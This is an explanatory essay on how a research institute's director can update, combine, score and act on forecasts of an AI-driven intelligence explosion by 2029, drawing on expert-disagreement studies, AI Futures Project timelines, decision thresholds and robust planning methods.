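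Even these small changes did not all come from the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited those policy responses. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned participants started from the history of more intelligent species driving others to extinction. New facts would not quickly resolve this difference. Participants proposed about 250 questions whose answers by 2030 might change their minds. One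 of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the researchers calculated that the answer would close the gap between a typical pair by about 5%.

The director's move from 5% to 10% is two to four times as large, in log-odds, as the typical movement in either group. This doesn't mean she is too easily persuaded, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and many had held their positions for years, whereas she has no position to defend. The participants' small movements do suggest that a third or fourth round of meetings would probably not make her five experts agree. She may learn more by asking each expert what they assume about how fast the world changes.

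Nor has time shown clearly which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the experts did better on three tests of language models:

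| Benchmark | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the three ratios are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A combined ratio of 2 or 3 in favour of the experts is therefore fairer than the 17 or so that comes from multiplying them. This is a modest reason to lean towards AI experts on technical progress, but it is little help in judging who is right about extinction or an intelligence explosion.

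### Whether to split the difference

The small movements in these studies would be hard to reconcile with a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people can't end up disagreeing if they start with identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final probabilities. But people rarely start with identical probabilities, and they often can't be sure that others are reporting honestly. A lasting disagreement shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, but it doesn't show who should move.

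Philosophers have debated a narrower case, in which two people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and still disagree. They call such people epistemic peers. Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that each should give the other's view as much weight as their own. David Christensen reaches a similar conclusion in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), using the example of two friends, both usually right, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. The first can't reasonably insist that the second made the mistake just because $45 is wrong, since the answer is what they disagree about. Both should become much less confident until they have checked.

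Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference ignores the original evidence. He argues that a person should consider everything relevant, including both the peer's opinion and the facts they both judged. Suppose the evidence really supports 5%. The director reads it correctly, but an equally able colleague misreads it and says 40%. If they meet halfway in log-odds, both end up at 16%, and the director has abandoned a correct judgement because of someone else's mistake. Kelly also objects that splitting the difference would make two people's careless guesses reasonable once they averaged them.

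Defenders of equal weight can reply that the colleague feels just as sure about their own reading of the evidence. If the director could reliably tell which of them had made the mistake, the two would not be peers. This reply is persuasive when neither can explain their judgement, and less so when they can compare their reasoning.

The director and her experts are not strictly peers, because they know far more about training AI models and she knows more about her funders and staff. Elga's approach also covers such cases. She would estimate how likely each side would be to be right if they disagreed. He would advise her to do this before she hears the experts' numbers, because otherwise she may decide that an expert is unreliable only because he said 60%. If she thinks she and the panel are equally likely to be right, she moves halfway toward the panel's view.

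Kelly would encourage her to examine the experts' reasons and give less weight to a forecast that rests on a mistake. Suppose the expert who said 60% relied on Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress would reach ten times its starting pace in about a year and a half. That calculation assumes that adding researchers makes each one more productive, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. If she drops the 60% forecast, the pooled forecast falls to 12% and her own to 8%. Christensen could accept this too, because the objection comes from researchers outside her dispute with the expert.

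This freedom is easy to abuse, because people tend to look hardest for mistakes in the forecasts that differ most from their own. If she checks one extreme, she has to check the other as carefully. The expert who said 2% might also have a weak argument, and leaving out that answer instead would raise the pooled forecast to 28% and her own to 12%.

When she has only the experts' numbers, the two positions have much the same implications. She has little technical evidence of her own, so even Kelly would have her rely heavily on people who have more. The positions differ once she has heard the experts' reasons and found some of them weak.

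### New data or a new question

Experts revise their forecasts, and the director will be tempted to follow each revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave earlier dates than before for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

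Part of the reason was that Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, and part was that METR had changed its set of tasks. The two forecasters also cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They based these revisions on the new models, the new tasks and further analysis, so counting both the models' results and the shorter doubling time as evidence would use the same data twice.

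Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with an 80% success rate, from three years of a person's work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings in task length. At a constant four months per doubling, that accounts for about six months of his year-and-a-half revision. The milestone's definition stayed the same, so this change reflects his judgment of what it takes to reach it, and another person could see the same model and disagree.

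Some forecast revisions reflect no new information about AI. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (January 2026) corrected press reports that had misread their updates. To reduce confusion, they also changed the default settings of the group's online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. Based on the two men's medians at the time, a visitor could have seen the predicted date move forward by about two years even though neither had changed his mind.

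The most important change for the director came in the mid-2026 update. The AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. It now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which is almost exactly the director's deadline. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a serious slowdown, and that the milestone would then have only a 20% chance of arriving in time, her own figure should be:

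0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

Even that is not a probability that AI can do all of AI research, because the milestone covers only software engineering.

| Revision by the AI Futures Project | What changed | What the director should do |
|---|---|---|
| Results for three new models | Data | Update once |
| METR's new set of tasks | Measure | Update only if the new tasks measure ability better |
| Shorter doubling time | Estimate based on the data and the new measure | Don't update again for the same results |
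| Required task length cut from three years to one | Judgement about the milestone | Ask for the reason |
| Different default settings on the website | Display | Ignore it |
| Forecasts assume the fastest feasible progress | Question | Convert the figure before comparing it |

In the same update, the group predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo says makes him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for his versions of all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement between three methods whose inputs were chosen by one person is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who had not spoken to each other.

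### A record of each change

The director can avoid most of these mistakes by writing down four things whenever her probability changes: the exact question, the old and new numbers, the reason, and what would reverse the change. The last entry has to be consistent with the new number. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2027, AI systems will outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. If that happened, she would go to 30%. Her current 10% then requires her to fall to 5% if it doesn't happen:

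0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

She can't plan to raise her probability if good results arrive and leave it unchanged if they don't. If she thought such results had an even chance of arriving and would still raise it to 30%, her probability today should already be at least 15%.

| Question | Old and new number | Reason | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less begin before the end of 2029? | 5% to 10% | Five experts' log-odds average of 18% for a tripled pace, weighted one-half; assumes that most triplings would continue | Back to 7% if the three highest answers share a model; back to 5% if AI has not outperformed people on month-long research projects by the end of 2027 |
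| The same question, after the AI Futures Project's change of assumption in mid-2026 | No change | The group started answering a different question | Nothing to reverse |

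## Turning the belief into a forecast for the next one to three years

The director sees a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion begins within the next three years. Her budget has separate figures for 2027, 2028 and 2029, so she has to estimate how likely each start date is before the 10% is much help in setting any one of them.

### From a belief to a set of dates

Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that an intelligence explosion will happen eventually and thinks it equally likely to begin in any of the next 50 years. He therefore gives a 1.8% chance that it begins in 2027. A colleague gives only a 20% chance that it ever happens, but thinks it would have to begin within four years, while companies can still expand their computing power quickly. If she spreads her 20% evenly over those years, she gives a 5% chance for 2027, which is higher than his even though she is more doubtful that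 an explosion will ever happen.

A median date can be just as misleading. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median date for automation in mid-2032, but he also gave a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

The spread is wide because small changes to the inputs move the date by years. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project published a simple formula for when AI could take over programming at a leading company. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today, U the factor at which the company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles:

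months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028 counting from August 2026. If u were 1.4, meaning AI made programmers only 1.4 times as fast, the date would be December 2028. If d were also eight months, it would be spring 2030.

The formula covers only programming. AI would still have to learn to choose and interpret experiments before it could do all of the research, so the director thinks a start in 2029 is most likely. Assuming an acceleration begins by the end of 2029, she gives a 10% chance that it starts at the beginning of 2027, 30% at the beginning of 2028 and 60% at the beginning of 2029.

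### Building the mixture

A mixture forecast combines separate forecasts for several possible futures, weighting each by its probability. The director's default is that the best ECI score keeps rising by about 15 points a year, close to its recent pace. In the accelerated futures, it rises by 45 points a year, so a year's progress at the default pace takes four months. That is near the slow end of her definition, since two years of progress would still take eight months.

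| Future | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Three-year gain | Chance if p = 5% | Chance if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 95% | 90% |
| Acceleration from 2029 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 75 | 3% | 6% |
| Acceleration from 2028 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 105 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Acceleration from 2027 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 | 0.5% | 1% |

Raising the probability from 5% to 10% increases the mean gain for 2027 from 15.15 to 15.30 points (0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 45). The three-year mean rises from 47.25 to 49.5 points, and the median stays at 45. The chance of gaining 75 points or more over the three years rises from 5% to 10%.

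The 0.15-point difference in 2027 is far too small to notice, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the record on 1 January 2027 is ten points wide.

The table assumes that progress follows each path exactly, which it won't. If the three-year gain varies around each path with a standard deviation of 10 points, the median rises from 45.7 to 46.4, and the chance of gaining at least 75 points nearly doubles, from 3.6% to 7.1%. With a standard deviation of 15, that chance rises proportionally less, from 5.6% to 9.0%. As her uncertainty about ordinary progress grows, an explosion accounts for a smaller share of the chance of a very large gain.

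The mean also depends heavily on the accelerated pace, which is a guess. If that pace were ten times the default instead of three, the three-year mean at 10% would be about 65 points, though the median in the simple table would still be 45. Nobody knows whether the index would still measure anything useful at such a pace. The director should therefore plan with the separate futures and use the mean only to check her arithmetic.

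### When the forecast for next year would move

The director's start dates matter more for 2027 than the move from 5% to 10% does. Each cell below shows the mean gain at 5% and then at 10%:

| Chances for 2027, 2028 and 2029 | Mean gain in 2027 | Mean three-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 15.15 → 15.30 | 47.25 → 49.5 |
| One-third each | 15.5 → 16.0 | 48 → 51 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 15.9 → 16.8 | 48.75 → 52.5 |
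| All in 2027 | 16.5 → 18.0 | 49.5 → 54 |

If she kept her 10% but reversed the start dates, from the first row to the third, her mean for 2027 would rise by 1.5 points. That is ten times the effect of moving from 5% to 10% with the original dates. She would have good reason to reverse them if she came to agree with Kokotajlo and Lifland's November view that AI able to do every part of AI research is likely in 2027. Even in the last row, the median for 2027 stays at 15 points, because there is a 90% chance that no acceleration occurs.

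### Adding a slowdown

The departures from the default described so far all make progress faster, but progress could also slow if governments restrict AI development, investors lose patience, or chips run short. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used information up to October 2025 and could not rule out a plateau at roughly the capabilities of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but progress could still stall at a higher level.

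The director keeps the one-in-four chance of a serious slowdown that she used when converting the AI Futures Project's forecasts. She supposes that it would begin in 2028 and cut the pace to 6 points a year, the rate for non-reasoning models. The three-year gain would then be 15 + 6 + 6, or 27 points. With a 10% chance of acceleration, this leaves 65% for the default:

0.25 × 27 + 0.65 × 45 + 0.10 × 90 = 45

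The 90 is the average gain across the three accelerated futures. The mean is now 45 points, which by coincidence is what the trend alone would give. A forecast that gave only the mean would leave out a one-in-four chance of 27 points and a one-in-ten chance of 75 or more. If the chance of an explosion were 5% instead of 10%, the mean would be 42.75, so doubling that chance changes the mean less than including the slowdown does.

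### Which questions are sensitive

For any yes-or-no question, a simple formula gives the effect of changing the chance of an explosion:

change in answer = change in p × (chance if an explosion begins − chance if it doesn't)

Moving from 5% to 10% can therefore shift a forecast probability by at most five percentage points. A shift that small hardly matters for an event that is already 50% likely, but it can double the chance of a rare one, which is why the tails are so sensitive. For example, the chance of gaining 105 points or more rises from 2% to 4%.

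By contrast, the forecast for next quarter's benchmark scores barely changes. The director's mean gain for the first quarter of 2027 rises by less than 0.04 points. Her forecast for 2029 is more sensitive because any acceleration in her mixture will have begun by then. The mean gain for that year alone rises from 16.5 to 18 points, ten times the change for all of 2027.

Her forecast for staffing at AI laboratories depends on why she raised her chance of an explosion to 10%. Suppose she thinks a leading laboratory has a 60% chance of employing fewer researchers at the end of 2029 than today if AI can do all of the research by then, and a 10% chance otherwise. With her original 25% chance of full automation, the overall chance of a smaller staff is 22.5%. If she reached 10% by doubling the chance of automation, it rises to 35%. If she instead doubled the chance that an explosion follows automation,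 it stays at 22.5%. An institute that trains analysts for jobs at AI companies would care more about this difference than about the 10% itself.

### Errors that distort the dates

The most common error is to assume that an intelligence explosion will begin as soon as coding is automated. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60% within three years. On those odds, if AI took over coding at the beginning of 2029, superintelligence would probably arrive after the director's deadline. An explosion could begin before superintelligence arrives, but it need not begin as soon as coding is automated.

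Even nearly complete automation of AI R&D may speed it up only modestly. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that people always do some of the work and that AI does its share almost instantly. At 99% automation, each researcher gets 100 times as much done. But progress also needs computing power, so Kwa models research speed as proportional to labour raised to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. With computing power fixed, 100 times the labour would make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Kwa's model still produces enormous progress by 2035, partly because computing power keeps growing. He calls his assumptions deliberately conservative and says faster takeoffs are possible if AI develops superhuman judgement about research.

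Another error is to extend one doubling time indefinitely. Three years of doubling every seven months would turn a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 into about three and a half working months, while doubling every 89 days would turn it into about 40 working years. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that the faster rate would probably slow once reinforcement learning used most of a model's training compute. But growth could also speed up further. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much easier each doubling is than the last, and according to METR, changing that parameter alone could move the forecast date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

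A doubling time can also hide the minimum time each round of improvement takes. As Ord points out, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds.

People also tend to mistake a missed early date for a refutation. If 2027 passes without an acceleration, the director drops the 1% she had assigned to that year, and her remaining 9% becomes 9/99, or 9.1%. If 2028 is also quiet, it falls to 6/96, or 6.3%. She can become less worried about the whole period while becoming more worried about the coming year, because its chance rises from 1% for 2027 to 3% for 2028 and 6.3% for 2029.

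With the reversed start dates, a 2027 without an explosion starting would be much stronger evidence and would cut her estimate from 10% to 4.3%. If AI misses the milestone in her record by failing to outperform people on month-long research projects by the end of 2027, her estimate falls to 5%. That figure reflects what she has learned about AI's abilities as well as the time that has passed.

Published forecasts need the same treatment. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, his probability for each later year should rise by about a tenth of its value, unless he has learned something that changes his forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a disappointing year might leave its members less certain, because they would spread their probability over more of the distant future.

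### Scoring a forecast of something unlikely

If no intelligence explosion has begun by the end of 2029, the director will have only weak evidence that 5% was a better forecast than 10%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1.

Forecasters commonly use two scores, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

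| Probability of an explosion | Brier score if none begins | Brier score if one begins | Log score if none begins | Log score if one begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.11 | 2.3 |

The Brier score is nearly the same for forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, even if an intelligence explosion begins. The log score differs much more in that case, so it is better suited to rare events with large consequences.

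Including an accelerated branch matters much more than getting its weight exactly right. Suppose the index gains 45 points in 2029. A forecaster who expected 15, with a standard deviation of 5 and no accelerated branch, would score about 15 worse than one who gave that branch a 5% probability. Raising the probability from 5% to 10% would improve the score by only another 0.7.

The director also needs a question that somebody can settle. METR's pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute defined a tripled pace carefully, but it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide whether two very different models have equal economic value, and somebody would have to convene that panel. The ECI is easier to check. If the pace tripled, the ECI would rise 7.5 points more in a quarter than it would at the steady pace. Under the error assumptions used earlier, that difference would favour a tripled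 pace over a steady one by about 23 to 1. Even an acceleration that began in December 2029 should be visible by spring 2030, provided companies release their new models and the benchmarks can still measure them.

She would learn more in the meantime from smaller questions. She can score her default trend every quarter, and her forecast for month-long research projects at the end of 2027. She can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so she may never be able to score the 20% chance she gives to an explosion following full automation.

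The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 by its pace instead. In August it estimated that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. In the scenario, coding is automated at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would happen in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Measuring pace is more informative than marking each date right or wrong, but it assumes that events follow the same path at a different speed. The group's own review found departures from that path. For example, China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026.

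### Published forecasts that come close

Few published forecasts give both probabilities and dates. Neither Hobbs and colleagues nor the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assigns probabilities to its scenarios. One of the five British scenarios is a take-off, but that doesn't imply a 20% chance. For the original 2023 set, experts voted for the five scenarios they considered most diverse and informative from a shortlist of 13. The report also says the real future will probably combine elements of several scenarios, so a reader can't simply assign a probability to each. Both reports are more useful for testing a plan than for forecasting.

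*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the sceptics' objection that a single detailed story can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a better model for the director. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it asked 69 economists, among others, how likely different AI scenarios were and what they forecast for the economy, both overall and if AI progress was rapid. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid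 scenario (80% interval: 1% to 7%). If we treat the medians as averages, doubling the 14% would raise overall growth by only about 0.16 percentage points. As in the director's mixture, an unlikely scenario can matter a great deal without changing the overall forecast much.

The wording needs care, however. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's expert panel, pointed out that answers to a similar question give the chance that a scenario will match reality best, not the chance that everything in it will happen. The institute agreed to correct its report.

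The AI Futures Project gives the fullest treatment of dates. It weights the results of three forecasting methods and simulates the arrival of automated coding separately from what follows. Brendan Halstead then adjusts the results for what the model may have missed. The model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, which he found overconfident and lowered to 60%. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to allow for unknown delays. In three-quarters of them, he capped that interval at two, five or ten years, because AI might also speed up chip production. The director could borrow this structure, but she would have to add her own slowdown branch.

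## Choosing actions and deciding in advance what would change them

The director's median forecast for the next three years didn't change when she raised her probability of an intelligence explosion from 5% to 10%. Some of her decisions should still change, because it can make sense to pay for protection against an event that probably won't happen.

### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of B if an intelligence explosion began. If the probability of an explosion is p, the expected benefit is p × B, so the precaution is worth its cost when:

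p > C/B

If B is 15 times C, the threshold is 1/15, or about 6.7%. For example, a standby credit line might cost the institute $20,000 in fees over three years. If an intelligence explosion led funders to freeze their grants, the credit line would save the institute $300,000 in broken contracts and emergency redundancies. The expected saving is $15,000 at a probability of 5% and $30,000 at 10%, so the credit line is worth its fees only at the higher probability.

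It is easy to overstate B. Funders may react slowly, and if only half of all explosions would disrupt the institute's income before the end of 2029, the threshold doubles to 13.3%. But the rule also leaves out what the credit line is worth without an explosion. Suppose there is then a 10% chance that a large funder withdraws for ordinary reasons and the credit line saves $100,000. With both corrections, the credit line is worth buying when:

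p × $150,000 + (1 − p) × $10,000 > $20,000

This gives a threshold of 7.1%, so the two corrections almost cancel. The director combined her view with the experts' answers in seven ways, which gave probabilities from 6% to 14%. Five of the seven are above this threshold.

The timing of an explosion can matter as much as its probability. Suppose a break clause in the lease costs $6,000 and lets the institute leave at the end of 2028, which would save $100,000 in rent. An explosion that begins in 2029 would come too late for her to use the clause. She puts only four of her ten percentage points on 2027 and 2028, so the expected saving is $4,000. To justify the clause on those grounds alone, she would need a total probability of 15%, spread across the years in the same proportions. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that she will want smaller offices for ordinary reasons, the clause is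 worth buying even if she thinks an explosion is impossible.

### What waiting is worth

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but the director may also be able to wait. Her record already includes a result worth waiting for: whether AI outperforms people on month-long research projects by the end of 2027. She gives this a 20% chance, and the result will move her to 30% or back to 5%.

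With the original figures, buying the credit line today has an expected net value of $10,000. If she waits to buy it until AI has passed the test, her expected fees fall to $4,000. The expected saving is 20% × 30% × $300,000, or $18,000, minus up to $3,000 for the 1% chance that an explosion begins in 2027, before she has the credit line. Waiting is therefore worth at least $11,000, slightly more than buying now. But if banks raised their fees by half after seeing the same test result, waiting could be worth as little as $9,000.

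The same method gives the most she should pay for a better forecast. If she knew for certain whether an explosion was coming, she would buy the credit line only in the 10% of cases where she needed it, and her expected gain would be $28,000, which is $18,000 more than she gets by buying today. Even a perfect forecast is therefore worth no more than $18,000 for this decision, so a consultant's $30,000 fee can't be justified by this decision alone. A report that could only move her from 10% to 12% would be worth nothing here, because she would buy the credit line either way.

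Waiting is more valuable when an action is hard to undo. The director can decline to renew a credit line, but if she closes the training programme for junior analysts, she may need years to rebuild it.

### Lead time and warning time

Waiting for warning signs fails if preparation takes longer than the warning lasts. The institute needs 24 months to train a junior analyst. If clear signs appear six months before an explosion and the director hires someone that day, the analyst will be ready 18 months after the explosion begins. If AI advances at three times the normal pace, it will make four and a half years' worth of normal progress in those 18 months. The director may have even less warning, since it could take half a year of ECI data to distinguish a doubled pace from a steady one.

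AI companies face the same problem. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most of the safety practices companies would need take more than two years to prepare. They expect protecting AI software against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. If those estimates are right, a company that waits until it has six months' warning will start at least 18 months too late.

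Decisions also take time, and people may not be able to make them much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The director can reduce the problem by starting the slow, cheap part of a project early. Suppose an analyst's training takes 24 months. The first 18 cover general skills, such as checking AI-written research, and only the last six prepare the analyst for very rapid AI progress. The director can start the general training now, since the institute needs those skills anyway, and wait for evidence before paying for the rest. Once the general training is done, preparing the analyst after a warning would take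 six months instead of 24.

### Plans that work at many probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this way of deciding. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that probabilities of AI risks have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the cards, but forecasters of AI risk have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and the costs and benefits of each policy are uncertain too.

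This is a good reason not to trust the difference between 9% and 11%. But the director's decision implies a probability even if she doesn't state one. If the credit line costs one-fifteenth of what it would save, turning it down makes sense only if she thinks an explosion is less than about 6.7% likely. She can, however, look for a plan that doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND, an American research organisation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method is for choosing plans under "deep uncertainty", when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works or how likely different outcomes are. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal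 with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan would have in the same future. Suppose the institute can carry on as usual, adopt a staged plan that includes the credit line and some early training, or reorganise all its work around an imminent explosion. The losses below include the cost of each plan.

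| Plan | Loss without an explosion | Loss with an explosion | Largest regret | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | $0 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Staged plan | $60,000 | $960,000 | $460,000 | $105,000 | $150,000 |
| Full reorganisation | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected loss at any probability between about 5.5% and 49%. All seven of the director's estimates fall in that range, so she can choose the plan without knowing whether 7% or 13% is right.

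The table also shows that a threshold depends on the alternative. The full reorganisation is better than carrying on as usual above 25%, but better than the staged plan only above 49%, because the staged plan already prevents more than half of the loss at much lower cost.

Comparing options by their maximum regret doesn't account for how likely each future is, so the director still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. If someone added a future in which only a full reorganisation could prevent a $20 million loss, the reorganisation would have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely that future was.

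Adaptive planning adds rules for changing course. In *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave recommend choosing an initial plan, working out what could make it fail, and deciding in advance what to monitor and which readings should lead to a change. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended the idea in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), which describes how to map the points at which each policy would stop meeting its goals and the options that would still be open then. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences is similar, in that the authorities maintain and improve the existing defences, monitor changes such as sea-level rise, and postpone the choice of a major new barrier.

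Sea level is much easier to monitor than AI research, and it usually rises slowly enough to leave time for construction. The method is still useful to the institute if the director allows for shorter and less reliable warnings. She sorts her options like this:

| Type of option | Examples | Decision now |
|---|---|---|
| Good in every scenario | Training staff to use and check AI tools; the break clause; a written plan for a sudden loss of income | Go ahead |
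| Cheap to start and easy to expand | The credit line; general training for two junior analysts instead of six; an agreement with former staff to return at short notice | Start small and review each year |
| Large and hard to undo | Reorganising all research; closing the training programme; hiring six analysts on three-year contracts | Wait for stronger evidence |

Hiring six analysts is also a large bet that a junior analyst's work will change little by 2029, though it may look safe because the institute has always done it.

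### Three kinds of advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing early for some problems and leaving others for future AI systems to solve. For example, if AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a large manual search for new drugs today will not add much. They recommend acting now when a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, when preparation takes a long time, or when the opportunity to act will disappear.

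Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% share of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but a country that had already won would have little reason to share.

Their approach requires forecasting the order in which AI will acquire different abilities. If the institute postpones a research database because AI should be able to build one cheaply in 2028, but AI turns out to be unreliable at the job, the institute will have lost two years. Postponing is safest when the work would be quick to do later.

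Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: finding out how far AI companies have automated their research, developing ways to control an explosion, and preparing society for its effects. For the first, they suggest placing independent auditors inside AI companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants. To help control an explosion, they suggest war games that simulate one and, in their summary, a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. To prepare society, governments could write emergency plans and fund better medical defences against biological attacks.

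They want governments to build these tools in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, which is close to adaptive planning. But a government might activate them too early or misuse them. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Even disclosure rules can backfire. Some participants in CSET's workshop said that AI companies already share information with governments informally, and that strict legal duties could make the companies' lawyers more guarded.

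*Radical Optionality* makes a broader argument for building government capacity early. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, but that what this AI will be able to do is very uncertain. It argues that waiting for that uncertainty to clear has its own risks. This argument supports inexpensive preparation more strongly than it supports any particular restriction on AI.

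Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks whose form nobody can predict. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against attacks, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. They reject attempts to limit powerful AI to a few organisations because such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave many applications sharing the weaknesses of a few models.

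Their later essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), answers an argument that AI's emergent abilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, summarises its three objections: such interventions restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal government processes. These objections apply much more strongly to government restrictions than to an institute spending its own money.

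*AI Is Not Normal Technology* challenges the premise that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not stay gradual. The post still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, partly because faster progress would make strong defences more important.

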